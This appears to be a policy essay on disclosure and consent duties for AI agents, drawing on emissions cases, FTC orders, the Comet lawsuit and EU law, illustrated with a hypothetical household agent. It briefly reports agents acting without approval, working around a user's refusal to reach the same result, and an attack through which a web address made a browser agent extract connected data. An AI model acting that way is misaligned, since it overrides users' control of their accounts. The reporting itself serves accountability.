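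The duty continues after certification. When a manufacturer changes a model that is already in production, it must tell the EPA what it changed, why, which vehicles are affected and what the change will do to emissions. In March 2024, California enforced a similar requirement through a $46 million settlement with the engine maker Cummins, which had made undisclosed changes to about 120,000 engines after certification, according to the California Attorney General's *Engine Manufacturer Cummins Settles California Certification Procedure and Emission Violations Case* (2024). This is a useful precedent for agents, whose providers can change them at any time, though a system built around yearly car models might not work well for weekly updates.

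### Cummins and the harmless omissions

Two months earlier, Cummins had settled a much larger case over nearly a million Ram pickup trucks with its diesel engines. The EPA alleged that more than 630,000 had defeat devices that helped them pass official tests and let emissions rise in some normal driving. About 330,000 others had unlisted software that, as far as the government knew, did not raise emissions. The U.S. Department of Justice charged Cummins over both groups.

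Its complaint explains why an unlisted device is illegal even if it is harmless:

1. The application must list every auxiliary emission control device.
2. A certificate covers only vehicles that match the application "in all material respects".
3. A truck with an unlisted device does not match, so it has no valid certificate.
4. Selling a new truck without a certificate is illegal, and each truck is a separate offence.

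The maximum penalty was $37,500 for each truck sold up to November 2, 2015 and $57,617 for each one sold after that. Leaving a device out of the application was a separate reporting offence, with similar maximum penalties for each day. The EPA wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the failure to disclose the harmless software "also violated the Clean Air Act".

A company breaks the law if it forgets to list a line of code that turns on an emission control slightly earlier on cold mornings, even though the code makes the air cleaner. The rule is sensible because the EPA cannot know that a device is harmless until someone describes it. If manufacturers had to list only harmful devices, each would decide for itself which of its devices were harmful, and Volkswagen would have been unlikely to report its own. The regulations also allow some leniency, since the EPA may revoke a certificate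 over incomplete information only if it finds the failure "substantial".

Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion, the largest civil penalty ever under the Clean Air Act, and to recall the trucks with defeat devices. The other trucks did not need a recall. The company admitted no wrongdoing and said it had "seen no evidence that anyone acted in bad faith," according to The Republic's *Cummins agrees to pay nearly $1.7B*.

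Because the case settled, no court decided whether a harmless device makes a truck differ from its application in a "material" way. Cummins could have argued that it does not. The EPA also did not divide the penalty between the two groups, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much of it was for the harmless omissions, though it was probably a small part. The case shows that the government will treat an omission as an offence in itself, but it is weaker evidence of how severely the government would punish an omission alone.

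The EPA discovered the defeat devices in 2018 in its own laboratory. After the Volkswagen scandal, it had announced that it would test cars under conditions that drivers might meet in normal use, as well as on the published schedules. California began similar checks, telling all manufacturers in September 2015 that it would examine their light- and medium-duty vehicles for unapproved devices, as CARB (2015) reminded Volkswagen that November. A regulator can therefore make a laboratory test harder to recognise without testing every car on the road. Road tests are still valuable because a laboratory cannot reproduce everything that happens in traffic. Volkswagen's settlement required it to test its cars with portable equipment.

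Even so, the unlisted software stayed in new trucks until model year 2023, several years after the EPA discovered it. A list helps a regulator only if the company fills it in honestly or someone checks the product against it.

### Telling users or telling a regulator

A notice to customers would have solved most of the iPhone problem. Owners could tell that their phones were slow, and they could have fixed them cheaply once they knew the cause. A report to a regulator would have helped them little, because they would not have seen it and would still have bought new phones.

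The opposite is true of the diesel cars. Few drivers can judge how an engine should treat its exhaust, and a driver who was told about street mode might have preferred it. Most of the harm fell on other people, who breathed the polluted air but had no part in the purchase. A regulator can act for them, employ engineers to read long technical lists, and demand the underlying algorithms if an explanation looks doubtful.

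But a listing duty works only where a legislature has decided which functions matter. Carmakers must list devices that affect emission controls, and that rule would not have covered GM's sale of driving data. Phone makers had no such duty for functions that affect performance, so European and American authorities had to rely on general consumer law after the phones had slowed down. A duty to list every function of a phone would give a regulator more detail than it could review.

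Some functions of an AI agent call for disclosure to both users and regulators. If an agent can send emails in a user's name, its provider might have to tell the user about that ability and tell a regulator what stops the agent from sending thousands of emails to strangers. The user cannot test that safeguard, and it mainly protects other people.

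## What AI agents disclose today, and the law that already applies

Carmakers must describe their emission-control software to the EPA, but providers of AI agents mostly decide for themselves what to disclose. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 agents and found little public information about the safety of most of them. One of the 30 was Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI assistant. In November 2026 two Comet users sued Perplexity, alleging that the browser kept reporting the pages they visited after they had switched off access to their browsing history.

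American and European law can already punish a company that describes its agent falsely, but neither clearly requires the company to tell users everything the agent can do.

### How users miss what an agent can do

People usually know about a browser extension, a small program that adds a function, because they chose to install it. Perplexity's Comet browser installs a bundle of extensions automatically, according to the users' complaint summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Class Action Says Perplexity's Comet Browser Sent Page URLs* (2026). Someone who never installed an extension has no reason to look for one. The complaint also alleges that Perplexity updates the extensions without the user doing anything, so nobody would see an installation screen for a new function.

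Default settings can hide a function too. Comet's access to browsing history is allegedly on by default, and the setting that controls it also controls whether Comet can navigate the web and interact with sites. If so, a user who wants help filling in a form must also leave history access on.

A provider can also change an agent after people have paid for it. In a separate proposed class action, two users accuse Perplexity of "dramatically" reducing subscribers' services midway through fixed terms, without notice (Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*). They allege lost functions rather than hidden ones, but a provider can also add functions without telling users.

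Connectors, which link an agent to outside services such as email, create a different problem, because the user knows about the connection but may not realise what else can use it. Staufer and colleagues report that in 2025 security researchers found an attacker could use a web address to make Comet extract data from its user's connected services. The dentist's patient might connect her email to find one appointment and not realise that a link on an unrelated page could give an attacker access to her messages. Such connections are common, since 20 of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for attaching tools.

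Inference is probably the hardest agent function to notice, because it has no icon or switch. For example, a friend of someone who owns Amazon's Bee wearable may never learn that the device turned news she shared into a reminder.

Users of ChatGPT Agent type into the same chat window whether they want a fact or want the agent to do something on a website. Staufer and colleagues warn that people may not anticipate which requests will have consequences outside the chat.

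### What the AI Agent Index covers

The researchers wanted agents that act with some independence and that many people are likely to encounter. Each one had to:

- do most of a task with little human oversight;
- pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls, without step-by-step instructions;
- change things outside the conversation, for example by editing files;
- handle loosely worded requests across a range of tasks.

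An agent also needed one sign of importance: public interest (at least 10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to certain AI safety or transparency initiatives. It also had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming. This excluded tools that only write code or analyse contracts, as well as agents that companies keep for their own staff.

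The researchers used AI search tools to find 95 candidates and kept 30. Twelve were chat assistants, five worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 were platforms that businesses use to build their own agents.

The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in total. The fields cover the product and its price, the company behind it, its models, tools and memory, how much it does without approval, how it identifies itself to people and websites, and what safety testing it has had. They used only public material, such as documentation, websites and demos. They wrote "none found" where they found no information and "none" only where they had confirmed that something did not exist.

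They then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% replied, with substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents. Most entries therefore rest on an outsider's reading of the documents, though a second researcher checked each entry.

### Where the information runs out

The researchers found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or about 17%. Companies publish much less about how they have tested their products than about the products themselves. More than half of the fields on safety, evaluation and social impact were empty (135 of 240), compared with about 8% of the rest.

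| Type of agent | Safety fields with no public information |
| --- | --- |
| Business platforms | 66% |
| Browser-based agents | 60% |
| Chat assistants | 44% |

For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no results from the company's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about testing by outsiders. Only four had a system card (a document describing a system's risks and tests) about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Others relied on documents about the underlying model, which are a poor substitute because testing the model alone will not show how it behaves with an email account and a memory.

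Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. The agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one.

The index also records what users can see while an agent works. Ten agents provide a detailed record of their actions, and six others show only a summary of their reasoning. Twelve either offer no way to monitor usage or only warn users when they reach a limit. The dentist's patient might discover the screen captures after the first appointment if she had a detailed record that included what the agent observed as well as what it did.

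### What public documents cannot show

An index of public documents is a good measure of what a determined researcher can find out, but not of what users know, because a sentence in a technical manual fills a field in the index just as well as a notice on the first screen. Even the Sears licence would have scored very well by this standard. The 17% figure therefore probably understates how much is hidden from ordinary users.

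The safety gaps could be overstated, because a company may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing, or share the results only with business customers. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that they may have missed documents in languages other than English and Mandarin.

The most serious limit is that Staufer and colleagues did not test how the agents behaved, so the index could include false statements by providers. They chose Comet for one of their three case studies and criticised it for combining very high autonomy with minimal safety disclosure, but they could not have learned from Perplexity's documents whether one of its privacy settings worked. The index also describes the agents as of December 31, 2025, and providers may have changed them many times since.

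### Libiran v. Perplexity

Sean Libiran and Megan Martin, two Californians, filed their proposed class action on November 27, 2026, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Libiran says he installed Comet around February 2026 and used it for online banking and to look up symptoms and medicines. Martin says she installed it around April and used it to research child custody and to deal with the child welfare system. Both say they switched off the history setting and never opened the AI assistant during this browsing.

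According to Bot Mutiny, they allege that Comet nevertheless worked as follows:

1. One extension, which the complaint calls the Orchestrator, started when Comet opened and watched the tab in use.
2. When the user went to a new page, the Orchestrator passed the page's address to another extension, the Sidecar.
3. The Sidecar sent the address to Perplexity's server, with identifiers for the device and the visitor.
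4. This happened on every new page, and stopped in a tab only when the user began a conversation with the assistant there.

If the dentist's patient searches for "gum disease treatment cost", the full web address of the results page will usually contain those words. Some addresses also include passwords or account numbers, according to Slashdot's *Perplexity Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over Comet Browser's Privacy Lapse* (2026), which reprints part of Engadget's report.

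The plaintiffs themselves suggest an innocent purpose, which is that the server apparently used the address to prepare suggested prompts, such as "Summarize this article", for the assistant's side panel. They argue that this can't justify sending the address while the panel is closed, since nobody would see the suggestions. That seems right, although a company might do it anyway so the suggestions appear faster when someone opens the panel.

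These are allegations, and the court has not ruled on any of them. The complaint includes no independent test results and does not specify which versions of Comet it describes. Perplexity had not publicly responded by November 29, according to *Perplexity Sued Over Comet Browser 'Sending Browsing History' After Users Opted Out* (Faisal, 2026), and it appears not to have done so by early December.

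Perplexity could argue that the plaintiffs misread the setting. Faisal writes that the setting is labelled "Comet Assistant" in the browser, so the company might say that it limits only the assistant and not the rest of the browser. Perplexity might also say that the address of the current page is not a browsing history. This defence is harder to make because Perplexity allegedly wrote under the setting that Comet sends it data "only when necessary to complete your request", and someone who never opened the assistant had made no request.

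If the facts are as alleged, the closest parallel is Amazon's promise to delete Alexa recordings. In both cases, the control did not do what the company had promised, so a better-written notice would not have helped.

The FTC is not involved. The plaintiffs are suing under the federal wiretap law and California's privacy statutes, constitution and common law. They want Perplexity to stop the transfers, delete the data and pay damages, including $5,000 per violation for Californians under the state's privacy law. With a fixed sum, they would not have to put a dollar value on a leaked web address. Unlike the Alexa users whose deletion claim failed, Libiran and Martin both say they used the control.

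Outsiders should be able to check the central allegation because Comet runs on the user's computer. An engineer can switch the setting off, open some pages and examine what the browser sends, much as Edelman did with the Sears software in 2008. But this would not show what Perplexity did with the addresses once they reached its servers.

### The FTC's proposed statement on hidden objectives

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on AI systems that pursue objectives their users don't know about. Suppose a woman asks an agent to find the best dentist nearby, and the provider has designed it to favour a chain that pays a commission. She may be able to see all of the agent's tools and sensors without knowing that it favours the chain.

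Under the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company that steers its AI system "toward unexpected objectives" without adequate disclosure is likely to deceive people (quoted by the law firm Reed Smith). Its argument is that AI companies have advertised, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer they can, so people reasonably expect that. An honest mistake, such as an agent misreading the dentist's opening hours, would generally fall outside the policy.

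A company can avoid liability by disclosing the objective. But it must make clear that it is putting other objectives ahead of those its customers asked for or would expect, according to an extract of the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) published by Compliance Alliance. A disclosure "buried in terms of service" may not be enough, nor may a single notice that later marketing obscures (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The more the disclosure conflicts with what people expect, the more prominent and persistent it must be (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

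Under this standard, the provider of the dentist-finding agent could not rely on one pop-up at registration if it then advertised "the best choice, every time". A label next to each paid recommendation would probably be enough.

The persistence requirement is useful for agents. The Sears and Vizio orders focus on notice before collection begins, but someone may use an agent for years after seeing that notice and reasonably forget it.

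The theory fits hidden functions less well. An agent that captures the screen to find the right buttons is doing what its user asked, so it has no competing objective, even if she would have objected to the captures. The same is true of the note about gum disease unless the agent uses it for something else, such as steering her towards a more expensive insurance policy, which the FTC could call an undisclosed objective. If the note only stayed in the agent's memory, the FTC would have to rely on ordinary deception or unfairness.

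### Why the statement is politically contested

The FTC took up this subject because President Trump ordered it in December 2025 to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". When the FTC (2026) announced the proposal, Chairman Andrew Ferguson said public comments would help advance the president's goal of American dominance in AI.

The main target of the FTC's statement is a Colorado law on automated decisions, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The FTC argues that developers might distort accurate outputs to avoid liability for discrimination, and that federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict. PPC Land (2026) points out that no court has tested this argument, and that the statement does not define where ordinary safety training ends and "ideological steering" begins.

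Civil liberties groups want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue that developers cannot avoid making value judgments when they train a model, so there is no neutral version that the FTC could tell them to restore. They think a government standard of accuracy would violate the First Amendment. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects that the FTC wrongly treats any attempt to correct bias as a loss of accuracy.

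These objections mostly concern what an AI system tells people, so they have little force against a rule on what it records or which accounts it opens. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation accept this limit, writing that the FTC "retains ample authority" over AI companies' data practices, security claims and marketing.

### What Bilal Sayyed would keep

The most useful criticism of the FTC's proposed policy statement comes from Bilal Sayyed, who agrees with part of it. He directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021 and commented in a personal capacity. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he supports the disclosure standard as a faithful application of the FTC's 1983 policy on deception. He also agrees that a company's motive is irrelevant and that honest errors deserve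 different treatment.

Sayyed mainly objects that the FTC assumes what it should prove. It infers an industry-wide promise from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which he regards as vague boasts that consumers do not take literally. The FTC also cites a finding that over 90% of users do not check AI answers. Sayyed replies that this may be evidence that people rely on the answers, but it isn't evidence of which objectives they think the developer trained the system to pursue. Under the 1983 policy, the FTC would often need surveys or testimony to establish such an implied claim for each company.

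Sayyed also finds the statement one-sided because it condemns undisclosed steering for the sake of "equity" but exempts certain refusals and limits imposed for cybersecurity. A user whose request fails because of an undisclosed safety rule also doesn't get what she asked for. He argues that the FTC should produce evidence that people expect safety rules and not political ones, which may well be true.

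On Colorado, he argues that the conflict disappears under the FTC's own reasoning. A company could follow the state law and tell its users it had done so, and nobody would be deceived. This is convincing, at least if the disclosure is as effective as the FTC says it can be.

Sayyed would restrict the policy to claims that someone can check, such as whether a system followed a stated limit, consulted the sources it named or "avoided specified data". This would remove most of the political argument, because the policy would exclude questions that nobody can measure, such as what the best advice about a marriage is. It would still cover nearly everything that matters for hidden functions. For example, whether Comet sent page addresses after a user switched off the setting is a factual question about specified data.

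The Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC intends to apply Section 5. It could not create new duties, and a court would not have to follow it.

### Cases about claims and cases about conduct

The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over an agent's own behaviour yet. The AI cases that Sayyed and PPC Land list mostly concern sellers' claims, for example that a chatbot could replace a lawyer or that a scanner could detect weapons. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, also contrasts the proposed statement with the FTC's earlier focus on claims about capabilities. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies to report on their safety practices and data handling as part of an inquiry, without accusing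 them of wrongdoing.

This gap may matter less than it seems. In the Vizio and GM cases, the FTC also compared what a product did with what its maker had told customers, and nothing in Section 5 limits that comparison to televisions and cars. One new difficulty is that an agent's provider may not have planned the particular action. If an agent reads a user's old messages on its own while looking for an appointment, the provider could argue that it had nothing to disclose. But the provider gave the agent access to the messages and could have described that access in advance.

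A private lawsuit has come closer to settling who is legally responsible for what an agent does. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the agent in the company's Comet browser kept operating inside customers' Amazon accounts after Amazon had told it to stop. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals court set aside a preliminary injunction against the browser, and the case continues. According to Techdirt, the court reasoned that under the federal hacking law a person, not the agent, does the "accessing", and the hard part is working out which person. If that person is sometimes the user, users have an even stronger interest in knowing what their agents do with their accounts.

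### What Article 50 requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a disclosure rule that covers many agents. Under Article 50:

- providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious;
- providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect;
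- organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or to sort people by biometric features must inform those exposed to it;
- organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial, and the same applies to some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

People must receive this information clearly, and no later than their first interaction with or exposure to the system. The Act has exceptions, for example for some police uses. A breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

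The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which Article 50 applies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to add the machine-readable marks, but it did not propose delaying the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Business platforms generally left this disclosure to their customers. Six agents identified themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser would. Article 50 protects people, so it may not help a website that no human is watching.

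The Act does not define "agent", but Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that it regulates AI systems by what they do, and that agents plainly meet its definition of an AI system. They list Article 50 among the rules that apply to agents for customer service, coding, marketing and research. But they report that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, so providers had to work out the details themselves.

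### Knowing that it is an AI

If the dentist's patient lived in the EU and her agent phoned the surgery, Article 50 would require that the receptionist be told he was talking to an AI, unless that was obvious. He would not necessarily learn from this notice that the agent was recording him, or that it could send emails and make payments for her.

The patient would gain even less. She chose the agent and knows that it is an AI, so the exception for obvious cases would probably apply. If the provider told her anyway, the notice would be the same for a chatbot that can only answer questions as for an agent that captures her screen, reads ten years of email and remembers her gum disease, so it would not help her tell the two apart.

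Article 50 still addresses the risk that people will speak more freely to a machine than they should, or trust a voice because they think it is human. The disclosure it requires was not meant to describe what a system can do.

Other European rules fill part of the gap. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to tell people why their personal data is being used, who will receive it and how long it will be kept, and it restricts the use of health data. A provider subject to these duties would have trouble justifying a secret note about gum disease. But the GDPR covers only personal data, so it would not generally require a notice that an agent can spend money or delete files. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment take effect, providers of those systems will also have to describe the systems' capabilities and limits to the organisations that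 use them. An agent that books dental appointments would probably not count as high-risk.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's first task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, because these determine which laws apply. The patient would want to know much of this before she connected her email, but Article 50 does not require the provider to show her the inventory.

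## Disclosure and consent duties the cases support for AI agents

No regulator appears to have ordered the provider of an AI agent to tell users about the agent's tools, sensors or memory. The provider's duties to users have to be inferred from orders against companies like Sears, Vizio and General Motors. Some of these inferences follow closely from a principle the FTC has stated in general terms, but others go well beyond anything a regulator has said.

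Suppose a company sells a household agent called Hob, a kitchen speaker with a small screen. Hob can read and send its owner's email, pay with the owner's bank card and browse the web. It has a microphone and a lasting memory of the household. It also has a camera behind the screen, but the company has not switched the camera on yet. Dana is thinking of buying a Hob.

### Functions the buyer would not expect

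When the FTC loosened the Sears order in 2018, it explained that since 2012 it had asked companies to offer customers a choice about a data practice only when the practice does not fit their relationship with the company. It called prominent notices about expected functions "counterproductive". The Sears, Vizio and GM complaints fit this approach, since each alleged that the company did more with people's data than its description of the product had led them to expect.

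A company selling an agent would have to tell buyers about anything the agent can access, observe, remember or do that they would not expect and that might change their decision to buy it. If Dana asks her agent, Hob, when the school holidays start, she expects it to look for the school's email, but not to have read ten years of messages on its first night to fill its memory. The company should tell her about that first-night reading.

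This inference is weakest where the company has said nothing. On Ohlhausen's view in the Lenovo case, a company that advertised Hob only as "help around the house" might lawfully keep quiet about the overnight reading, because Hob would still do its job. A duty that reliably prohibited such silence would probably need new legislation, like the American bill on microphones in household devices.

A duty based on expectations could also disappear over time. If every agent read the whole inbox, buyers would come to expect it, and nobody would have to mention it. The narrower exemption that consumer groups proposed in the Sears case would prevent this, because it also required the collection to be necessary for something the customer had requested. Hob doesn't need ten years of email to find the school holidays, however common reading the whole inbox becomes. The groups modelled their wording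 on the FTC's own 2012 order against Upromise. The FTC rejected it on the ground that it would hinder welcome extras, but that reason is weaker for a product that can read a whole inbox.

### Who receives the data

The FTC has become stricter about how companies disclose who receives consumer data. Sears did not have to identify recipients, while GM must name them or link to a current list of names. Expecting the same of Hob's maker would be a small extension if it gives advertisers notes on what the household buys.

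An agent also routinely gives data to outsiders as part of its work. If Dana orders a pizza, the pizzeria needs her address, and no notice could list every pizzeria. The FTC's order against GM lets the company use or disclose data without consent when it does so solely to answer a driver's request, and does not count contractors that only follow GM's instructions as third parties. By the same logic, Hob's maker would not have to name the pizzeria or the cloud company that turns Dana's speech into text.

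That exception is too broad for some tasks. If Dana asks Hob to find cheaper health insurance, Hob might send her medical history to six insurers. This answers her request, but she may have expected Hob only to compare published prices. A sensible provider would make Hob ask Dana before sending sensitive information to anyone she has not chosen, though no regulator seems to have required this of an agent.

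### Before she pays

None of the orders against Sears, Lenovo, Vizio and GM requires notice before the sale. Hob's maker could meet the standards in all four and still not mention the dormant camera until Dana had the device in her kitchen.

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023), which has applied since September 2025, sets an earlier deadline. Before selling a product that collects and can transmit data about its use or surroundings, the seller must tell the buyer:

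- the type, format and estimated volume of data the product is "capable of generating";
- whether it can generate data continuously and in real time;
- whether it can store data on the device or a remote server, and for how long;
- how the user can access the data and, where relevant, erase them.

The provider of a connected service must also disclose what it will use the data for and whether it intends to let third parties use them.

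The phrase "capable of generating" is useful because it could include a camera that is off on the day of sale. But the Act covers only data that the manufacturer designed to be retrievable, and it excludes recorded content. Hob's maker might argue that a camera without software generates no data yet, and that kitchen videos are excluded as content.

The Act also leaves out much of what an agent does. It covers virtual assistants only when they interact with a connected product, so it would apply when Hob turns down the heating but not when Hob writes to Dana's sister. It excludes information that a company infers with complex proprietary algorithms, which probably includes many of the notes in Hob's memory. Most products from small companies are also exempt.

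These gaps fit the Act's purpose, which is to let owners obtain their data and take it elsewhere, for example to an independent repairer. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator that banned the Cayla doll, says sellers must provide details of the scope of data access and the options for it. According to the Act's preamble, a web link or QR code can be enough. A QR code that leads to a table of file formats would do little to warn Dana about a camera.

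A better rule for agents would combine the European deadline with the FTC's standard for notices. The box and the shop's website would state that Hob contains a microphone and a camera. Competitors can find both by buying a Hob and opening it, which weakens any objection from its maker that the notice reveals its plans.

### Apart from the terms

The FTC has been most consistent about where a notice belongs. In its orders against Sears in 2009, Vizio (FTC (2017)) and GM in 2026, it required a notice separate from the terms and the privacy policy. Judge Lasnik's more lenient ruling in the Alexa lawsuit might let Hob's maker disclose minor details only in its FAQs, but probably not something as surprising as the overnight reading.

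The FTC's GM order has two further requirements that matter for an agent that talks. A notice must use the same medium as the message it accompanies, or both sound and picture if the message uses both. If Hob talks Dana through the set-up while she taps her answers, it must read the notice aloud as well as show it. Nothing else in the message may contradict the notice, so if Hob sometimes starts recording by mistake, it can't tell Dana that it listens only when she needs it.

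A notice that Hob has to read aloud must be short. It could run as follows:

> *Before you use Hob.* Hob can read all the email in the account you connect and send messages in your name. It can spend up to $50 at a time without asking you. It can use any website where you are signed in, and can change or delete things there. Hob has a camera, which is off. We will ask you before we switch it on. The next three things are also off until you say yes. (1) May Hob use its microphone? It records after someone says "Hob", and sometimes by mistake. We delete recordings after a day. (2) May Hob keep notes about your household for later tasks? The notes include guesses. To start, Hob will read your old email. (3) May we give notes on what you buy to the advertisers on this list, so they can choose which adverts to show you? You can use Hob's other functions if you say no. You can change your answers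 under "My choices".

The first paragraph goes furthest beyond the cases. The FTC's privacy orders concern data that companies collect, and none of those discussed here requires a company to disclose what a product can do in its owner's name. But a mistaken payment can harm Dana more than a leaked list of television programmes, so a disclosure about what the agent can do in her name is at least as likely to affect her decision as one about data collection.

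### When one yes is not enough

Hob's three questions follow the GM order, which requires separate consent for each unrelated feature. Each consent must also be freely given and specific.

The FTC's statement in the Cox case about voice data from people's homes fairly strongly supports requiring AI agents to ask for consent to use the microphone, though no court has tested that argument.

The question about advertisers has the best support because the GM case centred on the same kind of secondary use. Under the GM order's rule against penalising a refusal, Hob's maker could not switch off the recipes because Dana refused the advertisers. The maker could tell her that Hob will forget her preferences if she doesn't let it keep notes, because remembering them is technically impossible without the data.

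The duty to ask before an agent remembers something about a user has the weakest support. Amazon's Alexa order deals with deleting data and does not require Amazon to ask before Alexa remembers something. The FTC's GM order covers data that an algorithm derives, but only if the result is a location or one of the listed types of driving or radio data. It would not cover an agent's note that a user is an anxious driver. The duty is therefore an inference from the FTC's general position that companies need express consent for sensitive information, such as health information.

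Asking Dana for consent once, at the start, is a small burden, and it is justified because the company can't know in advance which of Hob's notes will be sensitive. The same kitchen conversation may move from oat milk to a cancer diagnosis. Dana might find the question silly, because she is buying Hob for its memory, and the FTC's warning in the Sears case about unnecessary consent requests is convincing for a note that she likes oat milk. The company could reasonably leave the question out if Hob remembered only the shopping lists she dictated.

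### Switching on the camera

Six months later, an update lets Hob use its camera to see what food is in the kitchen. The company shows and reads out a new notice:

> Hob can now use its camera to see what food you have and suggest meals. It will also see people. Hob sends the pictures to our servers, and we delete them after a day. A green light shows when the camera is on. May Hob use its camera? May Hob add what it sees to its notes about your household? If you say no, Hob will work as it did before. You can change your answers under "My choices".

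Dana's earlier consent to the microphone does not cover the camera. The Vizio order requires new consent after a material change, and the FTC noted in 2018 that it had also called for express consent when a company makes retroactive material changes to its privacy promises. The European Union asks for less. Under the Data Act's preamble, companies should tell users when an update changes the data they can access or when the purpose changes. This is notice rather than consent, and the preamble creates no duty by itself.

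The second question is necessary because Dana agreed to the notes when Hob could only hear and read. With a camera, the notes might also include the medicine on the counter or a new partner at breakfast. The company has not asked to give advertisers what the camera captures, so it is not allowed to, even if Dana had agreed to share notes on what she buys.

If Dana closes the notice without answering, the camera stays off. The GM order states that closing a message is not consent. Dana knew about the camera before she bought Hob, so the update does not put her in the same position as the Nest owners.

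Providers change agents so often that a new notice each time could become tiresome. A workable test is whether an update makes any sentence in the existing notice untrue or incomplete. Raising Hob's spending limit from $50 to $100 would do so, but improving its recipes would not. This test is also an inference, since the Vizio order doesn't define "material". A company could try to escape it with a vague notice that Hob "uses your accounts and surroundings", which would remain true after almost any update. But agreeing to that notice would not give the specific consent that the GM order requires.

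### A memory that users can read and correct

Dana's yes at the start cannot cover a guess that Hob makes next spring. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, propose a remedy for this. They studied 22 agent systems and argue that governments should regulate what users see and control, much as laws already require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. They identify six features that a law could require:

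- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions;
- controls to interrupt the agent or take over from it;
- a "watch mode", in which the user must supervise the agent on sensitive sites;
- rules that users can set themselves, for example on when the agent must ask;
- a memory that users can inspect and edit;
- a display showing whether the agent is confined to a safe environment, and whether the confinement is working.

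With a page for editing the agent's memory, Dana could find and delete the note "may be pregnant". Feng and colleagues want such a page to be easy to find and only a few clicks away. The cases support access and deletion, since GM must let drivers request a copy of their data and ask for its deletion, but they do not support a right to correct an agent's guess. The Alexa case shows that the page would mislead Dana if it deleted only the visible note and left copies elsewhere.

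The page creates its own privacy problem, because anyone in the house could read the note about the pregnancy. The European Union asks manufacturers, in the Data Act's preamble, to allow separate accounts for products that several people typically use. Hob would need separate accounts too, and would have to keep each person's notes apart.

Watch mode could reduce screen captures, since Feng and colleagues report that OpenAI's Operator stopped taking regular screenshots in this mode. They admit that a user who is supposed to be watching may not pay attention. They also recommend that regulators start with the features companies have the least commercial reason to build, and test how the rules affect users. Editable memory may also deserve priority, even though users like it, because a company that sells what an agent remembers has a reason to make the page for editing it hard to find.

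Rules about controls help only if the controls work. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". They also found no way in the app to withdraw Claude Cowork's access to a folder. New sessions did not inherit the permission, but old ones kept it. They could not set any permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

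The researchers could not see how these products worked internally, and the products may have changed since. On the researchers' findings, Cowork would have fallen short of the GM order, which requires a simple and easily found way to withdraw consent. Research prototypes were not much better, as only six of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission.

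### Tools that can do almost anything

Hob's browser is a single tool, but Hob could use it to book a flight, delete Dana's photographs or file her tax return. A list of Hob's tools would therefore tell her little about what it might do, and there are too many possible actions to list them all.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) instead describes actions by their consequences, using four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. Dana can understand "spend money" without knowing which tool Hob would use, and Hob's notice is written the same way.

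A provider could partly automate the sorting. Three people labelled 120 tools, and a language model's labels matched their main label for 90% of the 100 tools it had not seen. But when Yan simulated a ban on each category, the model's mistakes let 14% of the forbidden tools through. The model also relied on the tools' descriptions, which might be false. It could help a company draft a notice for its staff to check, but it isn't reliable enough to protect Dana's bank account.

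The wording also has to make sense to people using an agent at home. D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025) argue in *ADEPTS*, a framework from Meta, that design teams lack a concise vocabulary for what an agent should be able to do. Their terms include "actuation" and "disambiguation", which may help designers but would mean little to home users.

Even a good list of consequences will not stop an agent from doing more than its user wanted. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but went beyond the task. When a user refused one action, an agent might look for another way to get the same result.

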